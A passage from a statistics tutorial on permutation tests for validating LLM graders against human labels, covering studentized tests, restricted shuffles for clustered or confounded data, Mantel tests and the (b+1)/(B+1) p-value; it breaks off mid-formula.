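| Spearman | Independent, bell-shaped | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Spearman | Sum and difference of two heavy-tailed numbers | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| Spearman | Half the items correlated at 0.9, half at −0.9 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
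| Spearman | Points on a circle | 0.2% | 4.8% |

The mixture of 0.9 and −0.9 is close to the random-sign example. Ranking reduces the problem, since no item can be more extreme than first or last, but doesn't eliminate it. The studentized Pearson test also needs a fair number of items when tails are heavy. On the sum-and-difference data, it rejected 11.4% of the time with 50 items and 9.8% with 100. The ordinary test was much worse, at 24.4% and 29.6%.

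Studentizing also reduces the number of significant results with the wrong sign. DiCiccio and Romano simulated the round cloud with a true correlation of 0.1. With 200 items, the ordinary test gave a significant negative correlation in 2.2% of samples and the studentized test in 0.4%.

On real data the two tests can disagree a lot. DiCiccio and Romano tested the correlation between the numbers of sheep and cattle on 19 large Australian farms and got a p-value of 0.039 from the ordinary test and 0.167 from the studentized one. One farm, with 150 sheep and 707 cattle, supplies about two-thirds of the sum of products. Yu and Hutson report a similar case for the activity of two genes in 18 breast cancer samples, where Spearman's $\rho$ was 0.41 and the p-values were 0.033 (ordinary) and 0.081 (studentized). The full set of about 1,200 samples showed no positive correlation, but this is only suggestive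 because the 18 samples came from one rare type of tumour.

The studentized test's protection comes with a loss of power in small samples. In a set of 462 people, blood pressure and obesity had a correlation of 0.23. DiCiccio and Romano drew 1,000 random subsets of 30 people. The ordinary test detected the correlation in 279 subsets and the studentized test in 221. DiCiccio and Romano prove that the loss becomes negligible in large samples of bell-shaped data. The loss is acceptable for anyone who wants to report the direction of a correlation. *PermCor*, a package for the statistics language R by Fang, Yu and Hutson, provides both tests.

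### Relationships that a correlation misses

People may prefer medium-length answers to very short or very long ones. If a grader scores only length, its scores contain a lot of information about the labels, but the correlation can still be zero because the labels rise with length up to a point and then fall, and the two trends cancel.

In *The robusTest package*, Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues (2022) simulated the upside-down version, $Y = X^2$ plus a little noise. They used the standard formula-based tests, which have nearly the same null distribution as shuffling at these sample sizes. Pearson's test rejected in 36% of samples with 30 items and 38% of samples with 300. That makes it a poor test of zero correlation, because it should reject only 5% of the time, and a poor test of independence, because a good one would detect such a strong relationship in nearly every large sample. A studentized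 version of Pearson's test rejected about 5% of the time throughout.

They also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of independence. For every pair of cutoffs, this test compares the share of items below both cutoffs with the share expected if the columns were independent. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The test detected the relationship in 73% of samples with 30 items and in all samples with 70 or more. An analyst can also use this gap as the statistic in a permutation test. It is better for detecting whether scores contain any information about labels, but it can't show that the information is useful.

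The curved relationship also exposes a weakness in the studentized Spearman test. An item's rank depends on all the other items, which adds to the variance of $\rho$. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) gives a general variance formula with terms for this effect, which Yu and Hutson's formula omits. These terms are zero in the random-sign example, because the average label is the same at every score, but not for $Y = X^2$. Without noise, the general formula gives a variance of 1.8 and Yu and Hutson's gives 1.2, so in large samples the studentized Spearman test would reject about 11% of the time instead of 5%, compared with 14% for the ordinary shuffle. Yu and Hutson's simulations covered only symmetric patterns in which the problem doesn't arise. The simplest safeguard is a scatter plot of scores against labels.

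### Reading the histogram

Software usually draws the shuffled statistics as a histogram and marks the real one with a vertical line. It is tempting to take the distance between the line and the bulk of the histogram as a measure of how good the grader is. But the standard deviation of the shuffled correlation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, so the same correlation of 0.3 looks very different in two samples:

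| Items | Standard deviation of the shuffled correlation | Distance of $r = 0.3$ from zero | 95% confidence interval for the true correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.143 | 2.1 standard deviations | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 21 standard deviations | 0.27 to 0.33 |

The second line is ten times as far out, but the graders may be equally good. The larger sample only measures the correlation more precisely.

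The width of the shuffled distribution also depends on which coefficient is used. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) gives the variance of Kendall's tau without ties as $2(2n+5)/(9n(n-1))$. With 50 items, the standard deviation is 0.098, so a tau of 0.20 is about as many standard deviations from zero as a Spearman's $\rho$ of 0.30. Ties change the width for tau-b, but shuffling accounts for them without a formula because every shuffle contains the same ties as the real data.

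Shuffling breaks the pairs of scores and labels, so the histogram is centred at zero and doesn't show the uncertainty of the real correlation. The confidence intervals in the table come from a textbook formula for bell-shaped data. They could also be computed with the bootstrap, which draws items at random with replacement and keeps each item's score and label together. According to the University of Vermont's *Randomization Test on Correlations*, the bootstrap is mainly used to estimate a correlation, and shuffling is mainly used to test a hypothesis.

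Other statistics, such as raw agreement, have null distributions centred away from zero. For the two message raters, raw agreement averages 82% after shuffling, the same as the chance agreement in Cohen's kappa, so their observed 84% is close to the middle of the histogram.

Squared error is another. Write $H_i$ for the human label and $M_i$ for the model score, with averages $\bar H$ and $\bar M$. The mean squared error is

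$$\frac{1}{n}\sum (H_i - M_i)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum a_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum b_i^2 + (\bar H - \bar M)^2 - \frac{2}{n}\sum a_i b_i.$$

Shuffling changes only the last term, which averages zero. For the six chatbot answers the first three terms are 1.30, 0.47 and 1.36, so the null distribution is centred at 3.13. The real error is 1.91. Lower errors are better, so the p-value counts shuffles with an error of 1.91 or less. Three of the 60 columns meet this condition, the same three that reached the real correlation. The two tests always count the same shuffles, because the error falls whenever the sum of products rises. A permutation test on squared error is therefore a one-sided test on Pearson's $r$, and it can't show whether the grader's scores are at the right level.

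For decades, basketball researchers made a wrong assumption about the centre of the shuffled distribution. In 1985 Gilovich and colleagues had university players take 100 shots each, to test whether a player is more likely to score after a run of hits than after a run of misses. They compared the difference in hit rates with zero and found no evidence of a "hot hand". But when shots are in random order, the expected difference is below zero, partly because a run of three hits uses up some of the player's hits. If 50 of 100 shots go in, only 47 hits are left for the other 97 shots. Ritzwoller and colleagues recount that Miller and Sanjurjo shuffled each player's shots in 2018, found that the centre was negative, and concluded that the data did contain a hot hand.

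### Misreadings of the p-value

The probability that a significant result is luck depends partly on how common good graders are among those tested, so the p-value alone can't give it. Suppose a team tests 100 graders on 50 answers each, and 10 of them have a true correlation of 0.3 with the labels while the other 90 are unrelated to them. A test at the 5% level detects about 56% of the 10 related graders, which is 5 or 6, and gives a false positive for about 5% of the 90 unrelated ones, which is 4 or 5. Nearly half of the significant results are therefore luck. If 90 of the 100 graders were good, only about 1% of the significant results would be luck.

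The p-value depends on the number of items as well as the strength of the correlation, so a nearly useless grader can have a smaller p-value than a better one. A correlation of 0.30 on 50 items has a two-sided p-value of 0.034, while a correlation of 0.04 on 5,000 items has a p-value of 0.005. If scores and labels are jointly normal, a grader with a true correlation of 0.30 puts two random answers in the right order about 60% of the time. A grader with a true correlation of 0.04 does so about 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

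A large p-value does not show that the model has no skill. In the example of 50 chatbot answers, the correlation was 0.25 and the p-value was 0.08. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.49, so the true correlation could be zero or high enough to make the grader useful. A strong relationship can also produce a large p-value if it isn't a steady rise or fall, like the preference for medium length.

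Ritzwoller and Romano later calculated that the basketball study's 100 shots per player were too few to detect a hot hand of realistic size, so the original nonsignificant results were not good evidence against one. The evidence for a hot hand was not much better, because it came entirely from one player with a permutation p-value of 0.0008. Without that player's data, we can't reject randomness.

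## Deciding which labels may be swapped

Shuffling labels freely across all items tests whether scores and labels are related in any way, including ways of no interest, such as both being higher for texts from one website. A restricted shuffle, for example one that swaps labels only within each website, keeps this structure fixed and tests for any remaining relationship. The same data can give a significant result under one shuffle and a nonsignificant result under another, so the analyst has to decide which relationship matters before running the test.

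### Six exam questions

Suppose a person and a model each rate the difficulty of six exam questions from 1 to 9. Three are easy questions from a primary school test, and three are hard questions from a university exam.

| Question | Exam | Human label | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Primary school | 1 | 2 |
| B | Primary school | 2 | 3 |
| C | Primary school | 3 | 1 |
| D | University | 7 | 8 |
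| E | University | 8 | 9 |
| F | University | 9 | 7 |

Pearson's $r$ over all six questions is 52/58 = 0.90, but within each exam it is −0.5. The model's scores separate university questions from primary school questions, but they show no sign of correctly ranking questions from the same exam.

We count the arrangements by keeping the human labels in place and rearranging the model scores. The denominator of $r$ is always 58, so an arrangement reaches the real correlation if its sum of products is at least 52. In 684 of the 720 arrangements, at least one low score (1, 2 or 3) moves to a university question. The largest sum among these is 42, which comes from swapping the 3 and the 7 and putting everything else in perfect order, so none of the 684 count.

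In the remaining 3! × 3! = 36 arrangements, each exam keeps its own scores. The gap between the exams contributes 54 to the sum every time, because each exam's average is 3 points from the overall average in both columns and 6 × 3 × 3 = 54. The order of the scores within an exam then changes the sum slightly:

| Order of an exam's three scores | Number of orders | Change to the sum |
|---|---|---|
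| Same order as the labels | 1 | +2 |
| One neighbouring pair swapped | 2 | +1 |
| All three out of place | 2 | −1 |
| Exact reverse | 1 | −2 |

The real scores are all out of place in both exams, which gives 54 − 1 − 1 = 52. An arrangement falls below 52 only if both exams are reversed, or if one is reversed and the other is all out of place. This happens in 1 + 4 = 5 of the 36 arrangements, so the other 31 give a correlation at least as high as the real one.

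A free shuffle therefore gives a one-sided p-value of 31/720 = 0.043, and a shuffle within each exam gives 31/36 = 0.86. The same 31 arrangements count in both tests, but they are a smaller share of the free shuffles because only one free shuffle in 20 keeps the low scores on the primary school questions. The p-value of 0.043 reflects only the gap between the exams.

Both p-values are correct, but they apply to different uses of the model. The free shuffle is the right test for sorting a mixed pile of questions by level, which this model can do. The relevant p-value for ordering the questions within one exam is 0.86, so the model can't be used for that.

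The restricted shuffle also changes what counts as a high correlation. The 36 shuffled correlations average 54/58 = 0.93, so the real 0.90 is slightly below the average from random ordering within the exams. *HumanVQA* (2026), a comparison of people and models answering questions about images, shuffled each model's right and wrong answers within five levels of human difficulty and recomputed an index of correspondence with people. This moved the baseline down instead of up. Every model's index was negative after shuffling, so a model with an index of zero was doing better than its baseline.

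### Items from the same source

Suppose 200 texts come from 10 websites, 20 from each, and a person and a model rate how trustworthy each text is. Both judge by the website alone, so every text from a site gets the same human label and the same model score. The correlation between the labels and the scores is 0.3.

If the analyst shuffles the labels freely, the standard deviation of the correlation is $1/\sqrt{199} \approx 0.07$. The real correlation is more than four standard deviations from zero, and the two-sided p-value is about 2 in 100,000. But the data contain only 10 independent pairs of ratings, each copied 20 times. If the analyst instead shuffles whole websites, moving all 20 labels from one site together to another, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{9} \approx 0.33$. The real correlation is then less than one standard deviation from zero, and the p-value is about 0.40.

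Collecting another 1,000 texts from the same 10 websites wouldn't help. Reaching 80% power here would take about 85 websites, just as it took about 85 answers in the earlier example.

Real scores usually vary within a source too, and the size of the problem depends on how much. Let $m$ be the number of items per source, and let $c_H$ and $c_M$ be the correlations between two items from the same source, for human labels and model scores respectively. If the two columns are independent of each other, the variance of the sum of products is

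$$\sum_{i,j} \operatorname{Cov}(a_i,a_j)\,\operatorname{Cov}(b_i,b_j).$$

Each item contributes one term for itself and $m-1$ terms for the other items from its source. For a reasonable number of sources, this gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1 + (m-1)\,c_H\,c_M}{n}.$$

A free shuffle breaks up the sources and so gives about $1/n$ whatever the clustering. For the 200 texts, the consequences are as follows:

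| Correlation within a source, both columns | True standard deviation of $r$ | Standard deviation after a free shuffle | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.07 | about 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.07 | about 41% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 | about 70% |

The formula contains the product of $c_H$ and $c_M$, so a free shuffle is valid when only one column is clustered. For example, the human labels can differ between websites if the model's scores are no more alike within a site than between sites.

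*Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014), a review of permutation methods for brain imaging, describes the two basic restricted shuffles. An analyst can swap labels within blocks if all items in a block are related to each other in the same way, and the blocks may differ in size. An analyst can move whole blocks if they are the same size and their items are in a consistent order. When sources have different numbers of texts, analysts usually average each source and shuffle the averages. This is only approximate, since an average of 50 texts is less noisy than an average of five.

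Restrictions also reduce the number of possible arrangements. Swapping labels only within blocks gives the product of the factorials of the block sizes (the 36 above), and moving $B$ whole blocks gives at most $B!$. With four websites that is 24, too few for a two-sided test to reach the 0.05 level, no matter how many texts each site has.

Analysts often have to work out what the blocks are. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), 406 test items about Indian financial regulation came from 34 documents. Some items asked whether two documents contradict each other, so they belonged to both. The researchers linked any two documents that shared such an item and treated each linked set of documents as one cluster.

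How clusters are defined can also change the conclusion. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked whether MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, was large enough to separate each of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in its top ten. Four pairs were unresolved when the questions were treated as independent, six when they were clustered by their 14 subjects, and all nine when they were clustered by difficulty. No statistical procedure can pick the right definition, so the analyst has to know how the items came about and state which clusters the permutation test accounts for.

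Some data are clustered in two ways. Collections of machine-written summaries, for example, usually contain one summary of each article by each system. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, measured how well automatic graders' average scores for each system correlate with people's. They computed 95% confidence intervals from half of the systems and articles and checked whether the intervals contained the correlation in the other half. Across three datasets, intervals that allowed only for the choice of articles did so 58% to 70% of the time, and intervals that allowed for both articles and systems did so 82% to 98%. One of these datasets has 1,600 summaries but only 16 systems, so a correlation between system averages is computed from 16 points.

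The reverse mistake is to claim too much from a shuffle within blocks. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) shuffles experimental conditions within each of three text passages. This is a valid comparison on those passages, but, as the paper notes, three passages can't show whether the result holds for others.

### Several ratings per item, and annotators with different habits

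When three people rate each of 200 answers, the data can be arranged as 600 rows, one per rating, with the model's score for each answer repeated three times. Shuffling the 600 rows freely treats every rating as an independent item. If two people's ratings of the same answer have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula above the true variance is $1 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 2$ times the variance under shuffling, and a test at the 5% level gives false positives about 17% of the time.

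To avoid this, the analyst can either average the ratings so that each answer has one row, or keep each answer's three ratings together as a set and shuffle the sets. The same principle applies to the bootstrap. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) resampled each item's three ratings together for its confidence intervals.

A different problem arises when each annotator labels different items. Suppose a strict annotator grades 100 answers from an old chatbot, a lenient one grades 100 answers from a new chatbot, and the lenient annotator's grades average one point higher. The model grader also scores the new chatbot's answers one point higher on average, perhaps because of their formatting. If grades and scores are unrelated within each set of 100 answers, and both have a standard deviation of one point there, the correlation over all 200 answers is still 0.20.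 That is nearly three times the standard deviation of the correlation under a free shuffle.

The remedy is to shuffle labels only within each annotator's own set. If the researchers assign answers to annotators at random, shuffling labels across annotators is also valid, because leniency is then unrelated to the model's scores. Shuffling within annotators is usually still better, especially after subtracting each annotator's average, because differences in leniency add noise that can hide a real correlation.

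In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five people compared pairs of replies to hateful claims. No two people saw the same pair, so the researchers couldn't calculate agreement between them directly. Instead, for each person, they ranked the replies by their wins and losses and counted how many of that person's choices fitted the ranking. The figure was 83% to 89%. But each person made 170 comparisons among 130 replies for each claim, so a reply appeared only two or three times, and a ranking built from so few choices will fit them fairly well even if the person chose at random. The researchers therefore shuffled each person's choices 1,000 times within every condition to find the baseline for this design, which is needed to interpret the 83% to 89%.

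For several raters who all label the same items, statlab's *Interrater reliability*, from a Python package called permute, documents a ready-made test with strata.

### The same item under reworded prompts

Rewording a prompt changes model scores, so careful researchers ask the same question in several ways. This adds another kind of dependence, because a wording that raises one item's score tends to raise the scores of others.

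*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) studies the effect in *generative surveys*, in which a language model plays many consumers. Each simulated consumer has an age, gender, occupation, income and marital status, and answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it would buy a product. Helm and Priebe wanted to find out whether these consumers preferred sneakers or boots. They wrote each message in many equivalent ways, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" and "I'm looking to purchase some new trainers".

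First they checked for false positives by splitting the 50 sneaker wordings into two halves and testing for a preference between them. Both halves describe the same product, so a test at the 5% level should find a difference 5% of the time. The sign test counts how many consumers lean each way and compares that count with what coin flips would produce. With 50 simulated consumers, it found a difference in 31% to 72% of runs, depending on the model and the number of wordings, excluding one small model that always said yes. With 10 consumers the rate was at most 32%, so adding consumers made the test worse.

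The sign test assumes that the consumers are independent, but they all read the same wordings. If one half includes a few wordings that make the model answer yes more often, most of the 50 consumers lean towards that half. Helm and Priebe estimated that the consumers share between 9% and 48% of the variation due to wording, depending on the model.

Their solution is to treat the wording as the unit:

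1. For each wording $j$, average the difference between the two messages over all consumers. Call it $d_j$.
2. Take the mean of the $d_j$ as the test statistic.
3. Flip the sign of each $d_j$ at random, which amounts to swapping the names of the two messages for that wording, and recompute the mean.
4. Repeat, and find the share of means at least as far from zero as the real one.

On the split sneaker wordings with 50 consumers, this test gave a false positive in 2% to 8% of runs. It also gives researchers a reason to spread the same number of questions over more wordings. With 50 consumers and 100 questions per message for each consumer, Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model detected a preference between sneakers and boots in every run with 20 wordings used five times each, but in 49% of runs with five wordings used 20 times each.

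The figures for five wordings are puzzling, though. Five signs have only $2^5$ = 32 patterns, and the two that keep or flip every sign are always at least as extreme as the real one. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625, so the test should almost never reach significance at the 5% level. The reported power of up to 67% suggests that the experiments used a finer shuffle than the published algorithm. Helm and Priebe's theorem says that more consumers push the power towards 100% with any number of wordings, but for the same reason this can't hold for five or fewer at this level. The method needs at least six wordings, and preferably 20.

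The choice of model also mattered. Mistral 8B and Qwen-3 8B are the same size but preferred different products, and shuffling the wordings cannot correct for that difference.

When testing a correlation with human labels, how to treat the grader's prompt wordings depends on the claim. If the grader's final score is an average over five fixed wordings, the analyst can average each item's scores first and then shuffle items as usual. If the claim is that the grader would agree with people under any reasonable wording, the five wordings are also a sample, and a very small one.

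### Confounds such as answer length

People tend to prefer longer answers, and so do many model graders. A grader that only counts words could therefore correlate well with human labels. Length is a *confound* here, a third variable that influences both the scores and the labels.

The standard tool is the partial correlation, which removes the straight-line effect of length from both columns. Let $r_{HM}$, $r_{HL}$ and $r_{ML}$ be the correlations between human label, model score and length. Then

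$$r_{HM \cdot L} = \frac{r_{HM} - r_{HL}\,r_{ML}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HL}^2)(1-r_{ML}^2)}}.$$

If length has a correlation of 0.5 with each column, it alone produces a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between the columns, as large as the one in the earlier example of 50 chatbot answers. Tiwari checked for this effect in two small model judges, whose raw correlations with people were 0.275 and 0.340, by comparing each raw value with the partial correlation given the number of characters. The 300 responses in that study were three answers to each of 100 questions, but the bootstrap resampled them one at a time, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow.

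A free shuffle can't test whether scores and labels are related after controlling for a confound such as answer length. It gives short answers the labels of long ones, which breaks the link between label and length as well as the link between label and score. If the confound has a few distinct values, the analyst can instead shuffle labels within groups that share a value. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a *local permutation test*, and it keeps the usual guarantee on false positives. *UtilityBench* (2026) uses it with groups based on an item's source and whether its question is answerable.

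Length has many values, so analysts sort answers into bins and shuffle within each bin. This is only approximate, because answers in the same bin still differ in length. How much this matters depends on the number of bins. Suppose all three variables are bell-shaped, length has a correlation of 0.5 with both columns, and the grader has no other link to the labels. With 500 answers, a one-sided test at the 5% level behaves roughly like this:

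| Length bins of equal size | False positives |
|---|---|
| 1 (free shuffle) | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 9% |

The problem gets worse with more answers. With 5,000 answers and five bins, the rate is about 76%, because a larger sample makes the remaining small differences in length easier to detect.

Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, avoid bins by making some swaps more likely than others. The method needs an estimate of $q(x \mid z)$, the probability density of model score $x$ for an answer of length $z$. For two answers $i$ and $j$, the odds of swapping their scores are

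$$\frac{q(x_j \mid z_i)\; q(x_i \mid z_j)}{q(x_i \mid z_i)\; q(x_j \mid z_j)}.$$

Suppose the grader's scores average 2 for short answers and 4 for long ones, and are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 1. A short answer got a 3 and a long one got a 4. The odds of swapping these two scores are $e^{-2}$ = 0.135, a probability of 12%. If both answers had the same length, the probability would be 50%. Scores therefore move mostly between answers of similar length, and the shuffled scores keep their relationship with length.

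To produce a shuffled column, the computer pairs the answers at random, uses these odds to decide whether to swap each pair, and repeats this many times (Berrett and colleagues used 50 rounds). The copies must also be exchangeable with the real data, so the computer first runs the procedure once from the real column to get an intermediate column, then starts every copy from there. The real column and all the copies are then the same number of rounds from the intermediate column.

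Errors in the estimate of $q$ can push the false positive rate above the test's level. Berrett and colleagues prove that the excess is at most the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) between the true and estimated distributions of the whole column of scores. For an estimate with $k$ parameters from $N$ unlabelled items, this distance shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{nk/N}$. The method suits model graders well because their scores are easy to collect. A team with 200 human labels can have the model score 100,000 unlabelled answers and estimate the link between score and length very precisely.

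Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Berrett and colleagues cite a proof by Shah and Peters that, for continuous data, no test can control false positives under every kind of confounding and still detect anything better than chance. An alternative to rearranging the observed scores is to draw new ones from $q$. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) describes this method, called the conditional randomization test, for clinical trials, where the known treatment probabilities take the place of $q$. When $q$ is an estimate, rearranging is safer because it keeps the observed scores and its worst-case false positive rate is no higher.

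If the confound has a linear effect, the analyst can use the simpler Freedman–Lane procedure. The analyst regresses the human labels on length, then repeatedly shuffles the residuals, adds them back to the predictions, and regresses the resulting labels on both length and model score. Winkler and colleagues compared ten such methods in simulations and found this one among the two best, although it is not exact because regression residuals depend slightly on each other.

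Whether to control for length depends on the task. If longer answers are better because they are more complete, controlling for length penalizes the grader for a correct judgment. It makes sense to report the results both with and without the control.

### Shared difficulty in a panel of model judges

The same reasoning applies to correlations between the errors of different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models decide whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. A model's answer counted as an error when it disagreed with the majority of people. The errors had an average correlation of 0.391 over the 36 pairs of models.

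Some correlation between models' errors is inevitable because everyone makes more errors on hard items. Shuffling errors freely across all items would remove this correlation too, so the test would wrongly attribute it to the models. Kohli therefore measured each item's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed on it, sorted the items into strata by difficulty, and shuffled each model's errors separately within each stratum. This preserves the model's error rate at every level of difficulty but breaks any other link between its errors and those of the other models. The average correlation after shuffling was 0.060, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and none of 10,000 shuffles came near the observed 0.391.

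The comparison between 0.060 and 0.391 is more informative than the p-value. Kohli converts an average correlation $\bar\phi$ among $k$ judges into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}.$$

With the real correlation, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. With the correlation of 0.060 that shared difficulty produces, they would be equivalent to about 6. Most of the loss is therefore due to something other than shared difficulty.

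Kohli concludes that shared difficulty alone can't explain the correlation. This holds when difficulty is measured by what people find hard and split into a few broad strata. As with length, items within a stratum still vary. When Kohli used ten difficulty levels instead of three in a related analysis, difficulty explained 13.5% of the panel's accuracy shortfall, up from 7%. The unexplained part also includes the effect of items that are hard for language models but easy for people. These limits hardly matter to anyone deciding whether to pay for nine judges, because errors that models share are a problem whatever their cause.

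### Similarity matrices and the Mantel test

To compare people's responses with a model's, researchers sometimes compute the similarity between every pair of items, once from people's responses and once from the model's, and correlate the two sets of similarities. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) derived the similarities from 10-point ratings that people and models gave to single sentences, some of them idiomatic, sarcastic or full of slang. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each item appears in $n-1$ of them, so the pairs aren't independent.

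In an extreme case, people judge seven of eight items to be alike and one to be different. Of the 28 pairs, the seven that include the odd item get a similarity of 0 and the other 21 get a 1. The model's matrix has the same pattern with the same odd item, so the correlation is 1. If the analyst shuffles the 28 pairs freely, one in 1,184,040 arrangements matches perfectly. But a model that picked the odd item at random would match perfectly one time in eight.

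The *Mantel test*, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases, does this correctly by shuffling the items, not the cells, so that each row of one matrix moves together with its matching column. In the example its p-value is 1/8. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) applied a test of this kind to the 28 pairs formed by eight people, shuffling the people's names 10,000 times. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) shuffled the names of the images before computing the matrices, which has the same effect.

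The Mantel test has critics, mainly in ecology, where researchers use it to compare, for example, genetic and environmental differences between sites. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated pairs of independent variables that each varied smoothly across a map, so that nearby sites had similar values. With 50 sites and strong smoothness, a Mantel test at the 5% level gave false positives 25% to 40% of the time. With 200 sites, the rate rose to as much as 55%.

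The cause is the same as for texts from one website. Nearby locations have similar values of both variables, even if the variables are unrelated. Shuffling one variable across locations removes its spatial pattern, so the shuffled correlations vary less than real correlations between two unrelated variables that change smoothly across space.

Many ecologists relied on the *partial Mantel test*, which adjusts for the geographic distance between sites. Guillot and Rousset found that it fails nearly as badly, because a linear adjustment for distance removes little of the smooth variation. In a simulation with real elevations at 196 sites in Cameroon, the test's false positive rate was 27.5%.

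Legendre and Fortin concluded in a 2010 review that Mantel tests have correct false positive rates. Guillot and Rousset reply that the simulations behind this claim either contained no smooth variation or had it on a scale much smaller than the map. They also reject the advice to use the test only for hypotheses about distances, because distances are a way of representing data and the hypothesis is always about the process that produced the values. Their argument is convincing, but the Mantel test is still valid if the items are exchangeable, or if at least one of the two variables has no smooth variation and neither has a trend across the map.

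Similarity ratings of unrelated pictures probably meet this condition. Sentences from a few documents, or words from a few topics, probably don't, because both people and models will find items from the same topic alike. In that case, the analyst can shuffle items within topics, which tests whether the model matches people on distinctions within a topic.

### Which shuffle fits which data

A single dataset may need more than one of these shuffles. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks 13 models by the speed of the code they write, shuffles model names within each combination of problem and programming language to test whether the models differ. It shuffles language names within each problem to test whether the language changes the ranking.

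| Data | Valid shuffle | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated items, one label and one score each | All labels freely | A difference between groups of items can produce the whole result |
| Groups that differ in level, such as easy and hard questions | Labels within each group | Ignores any skill at telling the groups apart |
| Many items from a few sources, with conclusions about new sources | Whole sources, or source averages if sizes differ | Needs many sources |
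| Several ratings per item | Items, after averaging or with each item's ratings kept together | More raters don't add items |
| A different set of items for each annotator | Labels within each annotator's set | Needs several items per annotator |
| Two messages or prompts compared across several wordings | Sign flips, one per wording | Needs at least six wordings for a two-sided test at the 5% level |
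| A confound with a few values | Labels within each value | Loses items that have a value to themselves |
| A continuous confound, such as length | Conditional permutation test, or many narrow bins | Depends on a good model of the scores, or on bins narrow enough for the sample size |
| Errors of several models on the same items | Each model's errors separately, within levels of difficulty | Only removes difficulty as measured |
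| Two similarity matrices | Items, with rows and columns moving together | Fails if both matrices reflect the same topics or locations |

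## How many shuffles to run

After establishing which labels may be swapped, the analyst chooses how many of the permitted arrangements to examine. With a random sample, the sample size limits how small the p-value can get and affects how much it varies between runs.

### When to go through every arrangement

Eight items have 8! = 40,320 orders, and a laptop can compute that many correlations in about a second. Twelve items have 479 million orders and fifteen have 1.3 trillion, so testing every order usually becomes impractical at around ten or eleven items.

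Ties and restrictions on the shuffle reduce the number of distinct arrangements, so a full count is possible with more items. If people label 20 answers and rate ten of them good, there are only 184,756 ways to choose which ten, which is easy to count in full. With 40 answers and 20 good ones, there are 138 billion. If you have three exams of four questions each and swap labels only within each exam, there are 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 arrangements, compared with 479 million for a free shuffle. If both columns have two categories, a formula gives the exact p-value without any counting, as in the example of the unsafe messages.

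A full count has no random error, but rounding can still make its p-value wrong. Computers round correlations at about the 16th decimal, so two arrangements with equal correlations can appear to differ. For the six chatbot answers from the opening example, three of the 60 possible columns have a correlation at least as high as the real one, and one of them ties with it exactly. If rounding makes that column look slightly lower, the one-sided p-value drops from 0.05 to 0.033. The usual safeguard is to also count any arrangement whose correlation is below the real one by less than a tiny margin, such as 0.0000001.

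### Why the p-value is (b+1)/(B+1)

Suppose the computer draws $B$ random shuffles, and call a shuffle a *hit* if its statistic is at least as extreme as the real one. Let $b$ be the number of hits. The obvious p-value is the share of hits, $b/B$, but the correct one is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, the real statistic is equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places when it is ranked from highest to lowest with the $B$ shuffled ones. With $b$ hits it is in place $b+1$, and the probability of a place at least that high is $(b+1)/(B+1)$, which is the p-value. Ties can only lower the true probability, so counting them as hits is safe. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026), which shuffles group labels to test a fairness measure, uses this formula and notes that ties make the test conservative.

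Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, reach the same result by another route. Let $q$ be the p-value from a full count. Given the data, each random shuffle is a hit with probability $q$, so $b$ follows a binomial distribution. If the null hypothesis is true and the statistic is continuous, $q$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging over $q$ gives

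$$P(b = k) = \int_0^1 \binom{B}{k} q^k (1-q)^{B-k}\, dq = \frac{1}{B+1}$$

for every $k$ from 0 to $B$. All numbers of hits are equally likely, including zero.

The share $b/B$ is therefore too small to be a valid p-value. A test that uses it at level $\alpha$ has a false positive rate of

$$\frac{\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1}{B+1},$$

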